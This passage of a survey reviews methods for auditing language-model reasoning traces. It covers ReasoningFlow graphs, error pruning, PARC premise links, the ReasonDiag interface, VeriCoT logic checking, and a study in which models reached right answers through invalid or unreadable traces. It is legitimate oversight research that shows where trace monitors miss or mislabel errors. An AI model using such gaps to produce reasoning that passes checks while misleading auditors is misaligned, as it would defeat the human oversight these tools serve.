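Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) found in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* that language models' suggestions had a large effect on people's labels. They asked 410 crowdworkers to label quotes by theme, some with a model's suggestions and some without. GPT-4 scored an F1 of 0.47 against labels from people who worked unaided, and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The effect on ReasoningFlow's reviewer was probably smaller, because the crowdworkers' task was subjective and they were not specialists. Lee and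 colleagues accept that labels made from scratch would probably have given a lower score.

High agreement can also come from tuning. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes a similar graph for the traces of AI agents. A model agreed with people 95.7 per cent of the time, more often than people agreed with each other (92.6 per cent). But an expert had first revised the prompts and labels until the model's output matched the expert's reading.

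Link errors matter more than they appear to from the averages, because an auditor needs whole paths from the premises to the answer. If each link had a 0.65 chance of being right, a path of five links would be entirely correct about 12 per cent of the time ($0.65^5 \approx 0.12$). With a 0.87 chance per link, a path of five links would be correct about 50 per cent of the time and a path of 20 links about 6 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because F1 is not a probability, errors tend to cluster, and a link that connects the right steps but has the wrong label lowers F1 without breaking the path.

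The longest traces may also have the worst graphs. For 289 of the 1,260 traces, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed three times, so the team used Gemini 3 Flash instead, which scored only 0.583 on links. This second pass used about 2.6 million input tokens per trace, compared with less than half a million in the first, so these were probably the longer traces.

### Most errors lead nowhere

The links let the team follow a mistake forward and see whether it reached an answer. They had Gemini 3 Flash check each Reasoning step in the AIME and GPQA traces against the earlier steps linked to it. In the three reasoning models, 79.6 per cent of the faulty steps never reached an answer, 6.0 per cent reached a correct answer and 14.4 per cent reached a wrong one. An error can easily reach a correct answer in a multiple-choice test such as GPQA, where a model may write down the wrong chemical structure and still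 pick the right option.

These percentages are unweighted averages over six combinations of model and dataset, so GPT-oss-120B's 61 errors on AIME count as much as QwQ-32B's 3,398 on GPQA. If all 8,134 errors count equally, the shares are about 83, 6 and 11 per cent. GPQA accounts for 95 per cent of the errors.

The team also reports that 32.8 per cent of the errors that reached an answer contributed to a correct one. This differs from the 29.4 per cent implied by the rounded totals (6.0 out of 20.4) because it is the average of six separate rates. Pooling the errors gives 34.9 per cent. The main result is unchanged: about four in five errors never reach an answer.

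The checks that the team ran also support this result:

- They inspected 30 of the dead-end errors by hand. In 12 the model had switched strategy, in ten it had corrected itself, in three it had rejected an assumption, and in two the step was an irrelevant fact. Only in the other three had the labelling model missed a link.
- They relabelled DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces with GPT-5.1. The share of dead ends hardly moved, from 89.3 to 89.7 per cent.

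The split among the remaining errors is much less reliable. The same change of labelling model cut the share of errors that contributed to a wrong answer from 7.0 to 1.1 per cent. The error labels are also imperfect. Of 153 flagged steps the team reviewed, 30 contained no error and another 29 were only partly wrong.

### Showing only the steps behind the answer

If most errors are dead ends, an auditor could save a lot of time by checking only the steps whose links lead to the answer. Lee, Mukherjee and colleagues suggested this kind of pruning in an early version of their work, to shorten traces for training other models.

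In the lorry trace, a tool that follows the *infer* links back from the final "no" keeps the request and sentences 1 and 7 to 10, and drops sentences 2 to 6. It has to ignore the *attack* links, which would bring back most of the abandoned branch. The result is half as long and contains every stated premise of the final answer.

Evidence from puzzles suggests that pruning would usually keep the mistake that leads to a wrong answer. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned traces from Qwen3-8B into trees of intermediate results for logic puzzles, an arithmetic game and planning tasks, where a program can check whether each step follows and whether a branch could still succeed. Most wrong answers, but few correct ones, had a step that did not follow on the path leading to them. The model's own checks caught fewer than a third of these steps, which would leave most of them for a second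 reader to find.

But steps that the answer doesn't rest on may still have influenced it. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, studied ten reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, GPT-oss-120B and several Qwen3 models. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet draw a graph of each trace and mark the steps in abandoned branches, then calculated the failed-step fraction:

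$$\mathrm{FSF} = \frac{\text{number of failed steps}}{\text{number of all steps}}$$

"Failed" here means abandoned, so a correct step in an abandoned branch also counts as failed. If sentences 3 to 6 of the lorry trace are the failed ones, its failed fraction is 0.4. Among traces for the same question, those with a lower failed fraction were more often correct. This pattern held for all ten models in both mathematics and science, and was more consistent than the relationship between correctness and either trace length or the amount of self-checking.

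To test whether abandoned branches do harm, the team cut off 240 traces that had ended in a wrong answer, each just after an abandoned branch. They then had the model continue from three versions of the text: one with the branch left in, one with a short summary in its place, and one with the branch removed entirely. The table shows how often the model then reached the correct answer.

| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch summarised | Branch removed |
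|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first abandoned branch | 20.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last abandoned branch | 9.7% | 22.6% | 23.8% |
| GPT-oss-120B, first abandoned branch | 28.1% | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| GPT-oss-120B, last abandoned branch | 16.5% | 25.2% | 27.3% |

Removing the branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. Part of this gain may come from the restart itself, because every trace had gone wrong and a fresh start from an earlier point might help whatever the removed text contained. The team did not try removing an equally long stretch of successful work. The third row is better evidence that the content matters. There the summarised and removed versions restart from the same point and differ only in the summary, which lowers GPT-oss-120B's accuracy by about seven points. In the other three rows, the summary lowers accuracy by only one or two points.

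So an abandoned branch can affect the answer without being a premise for it. Pruning these branches loses little if an auditor only wants to know whether the argument holds up, but it may remove part of the cause if the auditor wants to know what produced the answer. Lee and colleagues also used attention masking to estimate how much one step influences another, and found that the estimates matched the written links poorly.

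Pruning can also hide a correct answer. Li and colleagues found that between a sixth and a third of Qwen3-8B's failing traces contained a complete, correct solution that the model then moved on from. Most of these traces ended in a wrong answer or ran out of space. When one ends in a wrong answer, a pruned graph would show the argument for that answer and omit the correct solution, even though an earlier rival answer is about the clearest warning an auditor could get.

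An auditor also can't easily tell whether the model was right to abandon a branch. Li and colleagues' expert reviewers needed to see each branch's history because they could rarely tell from the text. Even with that history, they confirmed only 32 per cent of the steps that the software had flagged as abandoning a branch too early. The model also returned to abandoned branches in 20 to 70 per cent of cases, depending on the task, so a tool that prunes branches while the model is still working could delete steps that the answer later depends on.

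A graph of premises alone would also omit expressions of doubt. ReasoningFlow treats these as Reflections, which it defines as steps whose removal leaves the reasoning logically complete. But Reflections help show which steps need checking. In the reasoning models' AIME and GPQA traces, 78.1 per cent of the steps that received a positive comment were correct, against 66.2 per cent of those that received an uncertain one and 45.6 per cent of those that received a negative one. The gap was smaller when GPT-5.1 labelled a subset of the traces, but the order was the same.

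Folding abandoned branches would be safer than deleting them. For the lorry trace, the folded line could read "three lorries, so yes: overturned by the repair". Rival answers and doubts about surviving steps should stay visible, and the auditor should be able to open any fold. None of these studies tested pruned or folded graphs with human auditors, so the time either would save is unknown.

### A cheaper map without links

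An auditor who mainly wants to find the turning points in a trace may not need a full graph. In *ReasonOps*, Lee, Queen and Zou (2026) built a map that takes much less work to make, using the way sentences begin. They searched 44,662 traces from 12 models for three-word sentence openings, such as "let me check", that appeared in at least 100 traces and at least three datasets. Software then grouped the 5,464 openings by meaning.

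This produced seven kinds of move, which the team named initiating, qualifying, grounding, inferring, hypothesizing, backtracking and constraining. The team did not define the categories in advance, but it did choose the number of groups that best matched a language model's judgement. Given descriptions of the seven moves, three language models assigned new passages to the right one 70 to 76 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for guessing. Labelling a new trace takes less than a millisecond because the software only looks up each opening in a list.

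A small model given only the sequence of moves could also distinguish a correct trace from an incorrect one for the same problem about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

A map like this could help an auditor find where a model backtracked, but these would be poor places to prune. Lee, Queen and Zou used a language model to classify 1,294 backtracking moves in science traces. It classified 85.4 per cent as rechecks of a single calculation or claim, and only 1.6 per cent as abandoning the strategy.

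The method can also miss an important turning point. In the lorry trace, it would probably not mark "Wait, the depot's note", because all three opening words have to be among the 2,000 most common in the collection and "depot" is unlikely to be one of them. The map also has no links between steps, so an auditor who found that sentence would still have to work out which earlier figures it overturned.

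## Linking steps to their premises: PARC and ReasonDiag

A ReasonOps map shows where a trace turns but not which steps depend on which. PARC (premise-augmented reasoning chains) records only those dependencies. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) proposed finding the few earlier steps each step relies on, then judging the step against those alone. They expected a checker to do better with less text because irrelevant text distracts language models.

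They define the premises $\mathcal{P}_i$ of a step $s_i$ as a set of earlier steps that meets two conditions:

$$\mathcal{F}(s_i \mid \mathcal{P}_i) = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathcal{F}(s_i \mid \mathcal{P}_i \setminus \{s_j\}) = 0 \ \text{ for every } s_j \in \mathcal{P}_i$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is 1 if the listed steps are enough to check $s_i$ and 0 if they are not. So the premises must be sufficient, and none can be redundant. In the lorry trace, the premises of sentence 9 (800 boxes over two days) are sentence 1 (two working days) and sentence 8 (400 a day), because checking the total requires both and nothing else.

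Sometimes more than one set of premises fits the definition. If a trace mentions the two working days twice, either mention can serve as the premise, and long traces often repeat information.

The procedure has four stages:

1. For each step, a language model reads the question and all the earlier steps, and lists the premises. The question itself can be one of them.
2. A model looks at the step on its own for mistakes in calculation.
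3. A model looks at the step alongside its premises and decides whether it follows from them.
4. A program follows the links and marks every step that passed both checks but has a faulty premise.

The team also tried asking models about one pair of steps at a time, which takes many more queries and worked less well. On correct solutions to grade-school problems, GPT-4o's F1 for finding premises fell from 0.91 to 0.86. Models asked about single pairs often counted the premises of a premise as direct premises.

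### Errors inherited from a premise

The fourth stage exists because a step can be wrong without containing a mistake. Suppose a solution reads:

1. 14 + 9 = 22
2. 22 × 2 = 44
3. 44 − 4 = 40

Only step 1 contains a mistake, since 14 + 9 is 23, not 22. Steps 2 and 3 calculate correctly from the wrong figure, so their reasoning is valid but unsound, and the answer is 40 instead of 42. Marking these steps as correct would be misleading because 44 and 40 are the wrong values, but marking them as mistakes would send the auditor looking for calculation errors that aren't there. Mukherjee and colleagues call such steps accumulation errors.

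This label points an auditor to one place instead of three and shows that the answer depends on it. Previous work mostly discarded everything after the first mistake, but with links an auditor can keep later steps that don't rely on it.

A checker that judges each step only against its premises can miss contradictions, because it never compares two steps unless one is a premise of the other. In the lorry trace, a checker that accepts "three lorries" in sentence 2 could pass both the "yes" and the "no". ReasoningFlow's *attack* links would record the conflict, but PARC has no equivalent.

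### How well PARC finds premises and errors

To test the method, the team built the PERL dataset from four collections of mathematics problems, including GSM8K (grade-school problems) and MATH (competition problems). Llama-3.1-8B, a small model without reasoning training, wrote the solutions. For each collection, the team sampled 50 solutions with the right answer and 50 with a wrong one, then had GPT-4o insert errors into correct solutions to make a third group.

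OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference labels for premises and errors. Two authors checked 71 of these and disagreed with four premise labels and five error labels. The scores therefore mostly measure agreement with another model, though the spot check suggests its labels were usually right.

GPT-4o found between 90 and 94 per cent of the reference premises, depending on the collection, and Llama-3.1-70B found 96 to 98 per cent. Both also identified premises that were not in the reference set, and on MATH these made up about 30 per cent of the premises they identified. GPT-4o's F1 ranged from 0.78 to 0.90, well above the best model's 0.646 on ReasoningFlow's links, but PARC has only one kind of link and its solutions are much shorter than reasoning traces.

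The team regards extra premises as harmless because a checker can still assess a step when given a few premises it doesn't need. That is reasonable for software, but a person reading a diagram has another line to follow for each extra premise.

Checking steps against their premises raised the average accuracy of the four larger models by 4 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model and the dataset. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell by about five points on MATH. The table shows how often two of the larger models labelled each kind of step correctly in GSM8K solutions with wrong answers.

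| Model and what it saw | Correct steps | Steps with their own mistake | Steps with an inherited error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, whole solution | 97% | 61% | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, premises only | 89% | 75% | 58% |
| GPT-4o, whole solution | 96% | 48% | 13% |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94% | 55% | 45% |

The biggest gain is on inherited errors, and the narrower view is probably not the main reason. When the models saw the whole solution, they had to choose among all the error types at once. With PARC, they answered two simpler questions, and a program worked out the inherited errors from the links. The smaller gain on steps with their own mistakes could come from the narrower view or from the simpler questions.

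The method also raises more false alarms. On MATH solutions that reached the right answer, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99 to 92 per cent and Llama-3.1-70B's from 96 to 78 per cent. This matters for audits of strong models, because most steps an auditor sees will be correct.

Planted errors were also easier to find than natural ones. Given only each step's premises, GPT-4o labelled 87 per cent of steps correctly in GSM8K solutions with planted errors and 65 per cent in solutions with natural errors. A tool tested only on planted errors will probably seem more accurate than it is on natural ones.

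### Puzzle traces, where a program can check the claims

PARC uses one model's judgement as the standard for another's. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) avoided this for individual claims by using logic puzzles, where a program has the rules and the solution. They tested models on 21 kinds of grid puzzle but analysed only one in detail, Tents, in which the solver places tents next to trees.

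Their software first extracts claims from the trace, such as "row 3, column 4 holds a tent", using fixed text patterns and a language model. For each claim, a second model looks for one rule of inference that derives it from earlier claims. If the rule needs a premise that is missing from the trace, the software inserts a placeholder to mark the gap. A claim that no rule derives is treated as simply stated. Finally, the puzzle program checks the claims against the clues and the solution. It skips claims about the half-filled grid, which made up less than 15 per cent of the total on average.

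No program checks the links. The team inspected 200 of the extracted inferences by hand and found 151 (75.5 per cent) fully correct. Most of the others lacked a premise. The program passes any tent in the right square, whether its position was deduced or guessed.

The team used these graphs to measure how focused a trace is:

$$\eta = \frac{\log|V| - H}{\log|V| - \log|C^*|}$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of claims in the graph and $|C^*|$ is the number needed to write down the solution. Every claim without premises starts with an equal weight, which flows along the links and splits evenly wherever they branch. $H$ is the entropy of the resulting weights, which is high when the weight spreads thinly over many claims. A score near 1 means most of the flow runs through a few claims.

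Across 85 solved puzzles, the score was unrelated to trace length (correlation −0.05) and moderately related to the share of claims that were true (0.33). The team also compared ten failed traces with 35 successful ones on grids of the same sizes. On average, the graphs of failed traces had 256 claims and 78 per cent of the checked claims were true, compared with 168 claims and 90 per cent for successful traces.

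The claim checks could help an auditor by showing exactly which claims are false. But they need a program that already knows the solution, and an auditor who has the solution can tell whether the answer is right without the trace. The graphs are also large. Even the successful ones averaged 168 claims for grids of at most seven by seven squares, and the team did not show them to any readers.

### Predicting right answers from a graph

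Two other systems use graphs to predict whether the final answer is correct. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, CoT2Graph. A small language model compares every pair of steps and labels the link between them as inference, background, observation, reflection, repetition or none. Software then merges repeated steps. A neural network designed for graphs makes the prediction using only the links and the position of each step, without the text of the steps.

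On GPQA's science questions, the network predicted whether answers were correct with 65 to 71 per cent accuracy for traces from three small reasoning models, compared with 58 to 66 per cent for a predictor that used only the length of the trace. The shape of a trace therefore helps predict whether the answer is right, but not much more than its length does.

The network was very poor at locating errors. A version trained to label individual steps recognised only 7 to 8 per cent of those containing a false or partly false claim. Banfi and colleagues explain that the links between steps don't show whether a claim within a step is false. They also found that in traces with wrong answers, the network relied more on steps that combine many earlier threads. An auditor could try reading those steps first, but the network's reliance on them doesn't establish that they contain the errors.

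*LCoT-GV* (Jaulmes and Alam, 2026) uses the text of the steps to link them. A small model judges whether one passage entails or contradicts another, which takes less compute than querying a large language model. Each new step gets up to three links from the passages that most strongly entail it and up to two from those that most strongly contradict it. The system averaged 77 per cent accuracy on a dataset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

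The graph contributes little to this result. When Jaulmes and Alam replaced the text of the steps with structural data, average accuracy fell to between 53 and 55 per cent, close to guessing. On competition mathematics, the full system did worse than a predictor based on length alone.

The text may also help for the wrong reason, by letting the system partly learn which questions are hard. LCoT-GV beat its closest rival only on GPQA and a coding benchmark, each of which has fewer than a thousand questions. The dataset contains 2,000 traces from each benchmark, so many questions must appear several times, and Jaulmes and Alam don't mention keeping all the traces for a question together when splitting the data into training and test sets.

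Neither team tested its system with people. A prediction that an answer is 70 per cent likely to be right could help an overseer choose which traces to read, but it does not help the overseer read them.

### Right answers from invalid traces

These predictors also take the final answer as the measure of a good trace. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, tested how far the two go together. They used iGSM, a generator of artificial word problems about nested quantities, such as the number of organs per manatee and of manatees per salt marsh. The generator records which quantities each calculation should use, so a program can check a trace step by step. It tests whether:

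- every name in a calculation has an earlier definition;
- each step uses exactly the quantities that the problem prescribes;
- the arithmetic is right;
- the trace ends with the quantity that the question asks for.

A trace counts as valid if it passes all four checks. This is looser than logical validity, because the program doesn't check whether a step adds or multiplies. A few valid traces therefore end in wrong answers.

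The team trained a 124-million-parameter model only on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations, then gave it harder problems.

| Operations in the problem | Right answers out of 4,096 | Share of right answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 7.5% |
| 21 | 3,185 | 12.5% |
| 22 | 2,776 | 21.4% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 31.6% |

Of the 750 invalid traces at 23 operations, 352 broke the fixed format so badly that the program couldn't read them, which doesn't prove that the reasoning was bad. Another 14 misused names or had steps out of order. The remaining 384 were well formed but didn't match the problem, almost always because a step used the wrong quantity. These 384 accompanied about 16 per cent of the right answers, which is a safer estimate of how often a readable trace was wrong than a figure that counts all 750.

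None of the 750 traces failed on arithmetic, so an auditor who checked only the sums in those 384 would have found nothing wrong. The auditor could find the mistakes only by comparing each step's inputs with the problem, which is a good reason for PARC to allow the question itself as a premise.

The wrong quantity usually did no damage because it happened to have the same value as the right one, or because a later step multiplied it by zero. These coincidences are unusually common in iGSM, where all arithmetic is modulo 23, so only 23 values are possible. The percentages therefore can't be carried over to other tasks, or to models thousands of times larger. But the traces also became less reliable on problems harder than those in training, and that trend may carry over, since it appeared even though the model was trained only on valid traces and had no incentive to hide anything.

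In another experiment, the team scrambled the first 30 per cent of the sentences in each training trace. The resulting model never produced a valid trace, yet it solved 75 per cent of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25 per cent for a model trained to answer without a trace. The partly unreadable text still helped the model compute, and a premise tree built from that text would not have shown how.

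### ReasonDiag's pipeline

ReasonDiag shows people premise links. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) first surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, who looked for errors in a sample trace. Several found the trace too long, and four said they couldn't trace premises to conclusions.

The system splits a trace into sentences and uses GPT-5 to label each one's role, such as planning or computation. GPT-5 then sets aside sentences that make no checkable claim, such as "let us consider this approach", and uses PARC's method to find the premises of each remaining sentence.

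A tool called Loki then checks facts by searching the web for evidence. To check logic, GPT-5 translates a step and its premises into formulas, and Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, tests whether the step follows from the premises.

In one of the team's examples, the question is how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The trace gives the launch year as 1992, but it was 1990. The fact check should flag the wrong date. The step that sets up the subtraction 2025 − 1992 follows correctly from that date, so it is wrong only because the date is wrong.

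Both checks are deliberately strict. ReasonDiag flags a claim as a factual error if the search finds conflicting evidence or no evidence. It flags a logical error if a step needs even a small unstated assumption. In the lorry trace, it would probably flag "so two lorries", because that step assumes the repair will last. The flag would be useful, but it wouldn't show the auditor which premise is missing.

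The interface has three linked views. The first is an overview that shows the steps along a line, with red arcs from each error to the later steps it affects. The second, below it, divides the trace into sections with short summaries and connects each step to its premises with lines. A green circle with a red outline marks a step that seems correct but depends on an error. The third shows the original text and scrolls to the step the user selects. Clicking a flagged step shows the evidence or premises behind the flag.

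### Accuracy and false alarms

The team tested the error detection on 13 long traces with 1,171 checkable sentences, which ten annotators had labelled. They compared it with GPT-5 answering a simple yes-or-no question about each sentence.

| Method | Share of errors found | Share of flags that were right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 with a simple prompt | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

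ReasonDiag found more of the errors than the simple prompt did, but about seven in ten of its flags were false alarms, and its F1 was lower. Chen and colleagues accept the false alarms because a user has to search the whole trace to find a missed error but only has to spend time dismissing a false alarm.

That argument holds if there are few enough false alarms. In four of the 13 traces, fewer than one flag in ten was right. One of these traces contained the true statement that any sum of consecutive whole numbers is the difference of two triangular numbers, which have the form 1 + 2 + … + n. For example, 4 + 5 + 6 is (1 + 2 + … + 6) minus (1 + 2 + 3). The web search found a similar but different claim, and the system treated it as a refutation. It then flagged a run of 18 steps that depended on the statement.

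Inherited flags of this kind made up 44 per cent of all false alarms. PARC uses the links between steps to trace many wrong steps back to one mistake, but a mistaken flag can spread through the same links to many correct steps. A user who traces the flags back to their source can dismiss them together, but only after recognising that the source step is sound, which in this case takes some mathematics.

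### What the user study can establish

Sixteen people from a local university, aged 18 to 31, tried the system in online sessions of about 50 minutes. Their fields ranged from finance to ocean engineering, and twelve of them used reasoning models almost daily. After a guided tour and free exploration, each participant thought aloud while working through two traces. They had to judge whether the reasoning was correct, locate the errors and explain them.

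In one 97-step trace, the model solved an arithmetic puzzle digit by digit. A mathematics undergraduate with little knowledge of AI filtered the display to show the final answer and saw that it was outlined in red. She followed the red path back to a step where the model should have borrowed one from the thousands column but hadn't reduced the thousands digit. She also noticed errors followed by clusters of doubt, where the model had caught an impossible digit and gone back to fix it.

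In the other trace, DeepSeek-R1 tried to answer how many at-bats the New York Yankee with the most walks had in the 1977 season. A doctoral student in machine learning saw that the model first gave statistics with phrases such as "I'm not sure" and later treated them as established, without any new evidence. He also found a branch about Roy White that the model had dropped before comparing White's figures with those of the other players. White was the right player, so a display that showed only the premises of the final answer would have hidden the most useful part of the trace.

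Participants rated the system highly on a seven-point scale, with averages of 6.25 for locating errors and 6.00 for judging correctness. The lowest average, 5.44, was for how clearly the overview shows errors spreading. In interviews, one participant said that finding the root cause still took a "fair amount of reasoning". Another said that once many lines crossed, it was impossible to tell which steps they connected. Some wanted the system to distinguish steps that lack evidence from steps that the evidence contradicts.

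A study like this can show that newcomers can use the tool after a short introduction, and reveal where the display confuses them. The two cases also show that a person can follow premise links back to a real error in a long trace. Chen and colleagues also conclude that ReasonDiag works better than reading plain text alone, but none of the 16 participants did the tasks with plain text. The reported results don't include how many participants found the errors or how long they took. High ratings are weak evidence of better checking, because people can feel that a tool helped when it didn't, and may be polite to the researchers who just demonstrated it.

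Both traces also contained serious errors, so a participant who trusted the red marks would have done well. To test whether the tool improves checking, researchers would need to give some readers the plain text, include sound traces with false alarms, and count both the errors readers catch and the correct steps they wrongly reject. Other teams have run controlled tests of graph displays, though not of ReasonDiag.

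## Supplying unstated premises: VeriCoT

ReasonDiag flags a step that depends on an unstated assumption, but the user has to work out what the assumption is. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tries to state it. VeriCoT translates each step of a chain of thought into logic and tests whether the step follows from what came before. If it doesn't, VeriCoT looks for a premise that would make it follow.

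### Steps that read well but do not follow

*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen et al., 2026) gives an example from a confidentiality agreement, under which the recipient may use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". It doesn't follow that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement, though most readers would probably think it does. The agreement may never state why the other party disclosed the information, and then the recipient could obey the first rule while breaking the second.

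The team relabelled pairs like this one from a public collection of contracts, accepting a conclusion only if it strictly followed from the text. They moved 71 pairs from "follows" to "undecided" and 14 the other way.

People leave premises out because readers can usually supply them and stating every one would be tedious. But the missing premise may be the doubtful one. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) discusses a tweet whose writer doesn't want a COVID vaccine because they would like to have babies some day. The argument needs the false premise that the vaccine causes infertility, and leaving it out lets the writer avoid defending it. Language models learned to write from human text, so similar gaps in their reasoning are unsurprising.

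### One gap, many premises

Boltužić and Šnajder (2016), in *Fill the Gap! Analyzing Implicit Premises between Claims from Online Debates*, asked three people to supply the premises that connect 500 pairs of claims. In one pair, a debater predicts that marijuana would bring six hours of empathy followed by paranoia and a third world war, and the conclusion is that legalising it causes crime. One annotator wrote six premises, including "Paranoia causes war", "War causes aggression" and "Aggression is a crime". This version is much easier to ridicule than that of another annotator, who wrote only that marijuana leads to irrational paranoia, which can lead to crime.

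The three annotators averaged 3.6, 2.6 and 2.0 premises per gap, and their premises had only 32 per cent of their words in common. They also disagreed about which gaps they could fill. One judged that 14.5 per cent of the pairs didn't match at all, while another put the figure at only 1.2 per cent.

*Implicit Knowledge in Argumentative Texts* (2019) attributes the variation to the annotators' lack of guidance on what to write. Detailed guidance doesn't remove the problem. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026), five annotators labelled 1,482 tweets about vaccination and immigration. They had to name the argumentation scheme behind each argument, write its rule as an "if … then" premise, and add whatever else the conclusion needed to follow strictly. Their agreement on whether a tweet left anything unstated was only 0.516 on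 Krippendorff's alpha. Part of the difficulty was a rule that only controversial content counted, which would rarely matter in a page of arithmetic. Software trained on these labels reached an F1 of at most about 0.67, however much data it had.

Logic can't pick out the right premise either, because adding "if these reasons are true, so is the conclusion" makes any argument valid. In *The Problem of Missing Premises*, the philosopher Trudy Govier points out that indefinitely many other premises would also work. If an analyst keeps adding premises until an argument is valid, any fault has to be in the premises. Completing an argument can also take many premises. Govier adds five to two short arguments about the history of common sense and suspects that even these are not enough.

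Govier also warns against too much charity, because a reader who wants to be fair may improve an argument until it is no longer the one the writer gave. This may be polite in a debate, but in an audit it can hide a mistake, as when the argument-mining pipeline corrected the one in the teacher passage without flagging it.

### How VeriCoT checks a step

VeriCoT first has a language model restate the chain of thought as a short list of steps. It then works through the list while keeping a growing set of established statements, $\mathcal{F}$. For step number $i$ it does the following:

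1. **Translate.** A language model turns the step into a formula $F_i$ in first-order logic, a formal language for objects, their properties and relations, and words such as "all" and "some". The model reuses terms from earlier steps where it can and defines new ones where it must. If it keeps failing, VeriCoT flags the step as *untranslatable*.
2. **Test for contradiction.** The solver Z3, which ReasonDiag also uses, checks whether $\mathcal{F}_{i-1} \models \neg F_i$, meaning that the established statements rule the step out. If they do, VeriCoT flags the step as a *contradiction* and leaves it out of the set.
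3. **Test for entailment.** Z3 checks whether $\mathcal{F}_{i-1} \models F_i$, meaning that the step must be true if the established statements are. If so, the step passes and joins the set.
4. **Look for a premise.** If neither test succeeds, a language model proposes premises from the question, the source documents or common sense. VeriCoT discards any that conflict with the established statements, combines the rest into $P_i$, and tests whether $\mathcal{F}_{i-1} \cup \{P_i\} \models F_i$. If the step still doesn't follow, VeriCoT flags it as *ungrounded*.

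A chain passes only if all its steps pass. In an optional further stage, a language model judges the added premises. It checks whether a premise attributed to a document is actually in that document, and whether a common-sense premise is acceptable.

VeriCoT still adds an ungrounded step to the established statements, so later steps can build on it and pass. PARC would mark those later steps as inherited errors. With VeriCoT, the auditor has to remember that any step after a flagged one may depend on it.

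VeriCoT also has no way to withdraw a statement, which is a serious problem for long traces because models often revise earlier statements. In the lorry trace, VeriCoT would first add "three lorries" to the set. When the model later corrected this to two, VeriCoT would probably flag the correction as a contradiction and keep the mistake. Someone would have to remove the abandoned branches before running VeriCoT.

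### The child-benefit example

Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with the question of whether Charlie qualifies for child benefits in 2023. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent, Bob. A document states that a child qualifies if they are under 21 and live with their parent.

| Step in the chain | Premise VeriCoT adds | Source of the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | The same statement | The question |
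| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | A person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year | Common sense |
| A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies | A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies | The document |
| Charlie qualifies in 2023 | None needed | – |

The second step contains the gap. It seems too obvious to need support, but nothing established so far connects a birth year with an age. VeriCoT supplies the missing rule:

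$$\forall x, y.\ \mathrm{age}(x, y) \le y - \mathrm{birthYear}(x)$$

This means Charlie was at most 2023 − 2005 = 18 years old in 2023, so the step follows. The third step follows because a rule that covers everyone under 21 also covers everyone aged 18 or younger.

Feng and colleagues add that if the chain had wrongly said "at most 15", VeriCoT would have reported a contradiction with the age rule. This is a mistake, because the rule sets only an upper limit, and an age of 15 satisfies it. The rule neither contradicts nor supports "at most 15", so the correct flag would be "ungrounded". To find a contradiction, VeriCoT would need a second unstated rule, that a person's age is at least the difference in years minus one. Together, the two rules make Charlie 17 or 18. The errors the solver can detect therefore depend on which premises the language model generates.

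### How many chains pass

The team tested VeriCoT on chains of thought from Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, a 2024 model that also did the translating. The questions came from ProofWriter (artificial puzzles with explicit rules), BioASQ (biomedical questions with research abstracts) and SARA (questions about US tax law). The team also ran a version that couldn't add premises, to measure how much the added premises matter.

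| Collection | Passed without added premises | Passed with added premises | Right answers among chains that passed with them | Right answers among all chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 3.3% | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ | 2.9% | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| SARA | 0.6% | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Almost no chain passed as written, even though the restricted version was lenient towards steps that drew on a document or common knowledge, which only had to be consistent with the rest. On SARA, the 0.6 per cent that passed is two chains out of 367. The large rise in the third column is good evidence that chains of thought rely heavily on premises they don't state. Two rival methods that also translate chains into logic passed between 1.5 and 14.8 per cent of chains.

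The share of right answers was higher among chains that passed (the precision) than among all chains, but the difference is convincing only on ProofWriter. About 86 chains passed on BioASQ and 56 on SARA, so the gains of three and seven points on those datasets could be due to chance.

A failed check is an even weaker guide to whether the answer is right. The published figures imply that chains that failed still reached the right answer about 61 per cent of the time on ProofWriter, 80 per cent on BioASQ and 79 per cent on SARA, so an overseer who rejected every failed chain would be rejecting mostly correct answers.

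Even with added premises, more than half of the chains failed on ProofWriter, three-quarters on BioASQ and 85 per cent on SARA. The most common flag was "ungrounded", which VeriCoT can also give to a false step. In one ProofWriter puzzle, a step in the chain was that no animal eats another except the mouse, which eats the tiger. The puzzle also includes the statement that the rabbit eats the dog, so the step is false. VeriCoT flagged it as ungrounded because it compares a step only with statements it has already collected, and it hadn't yet collected the one about the rabbit.

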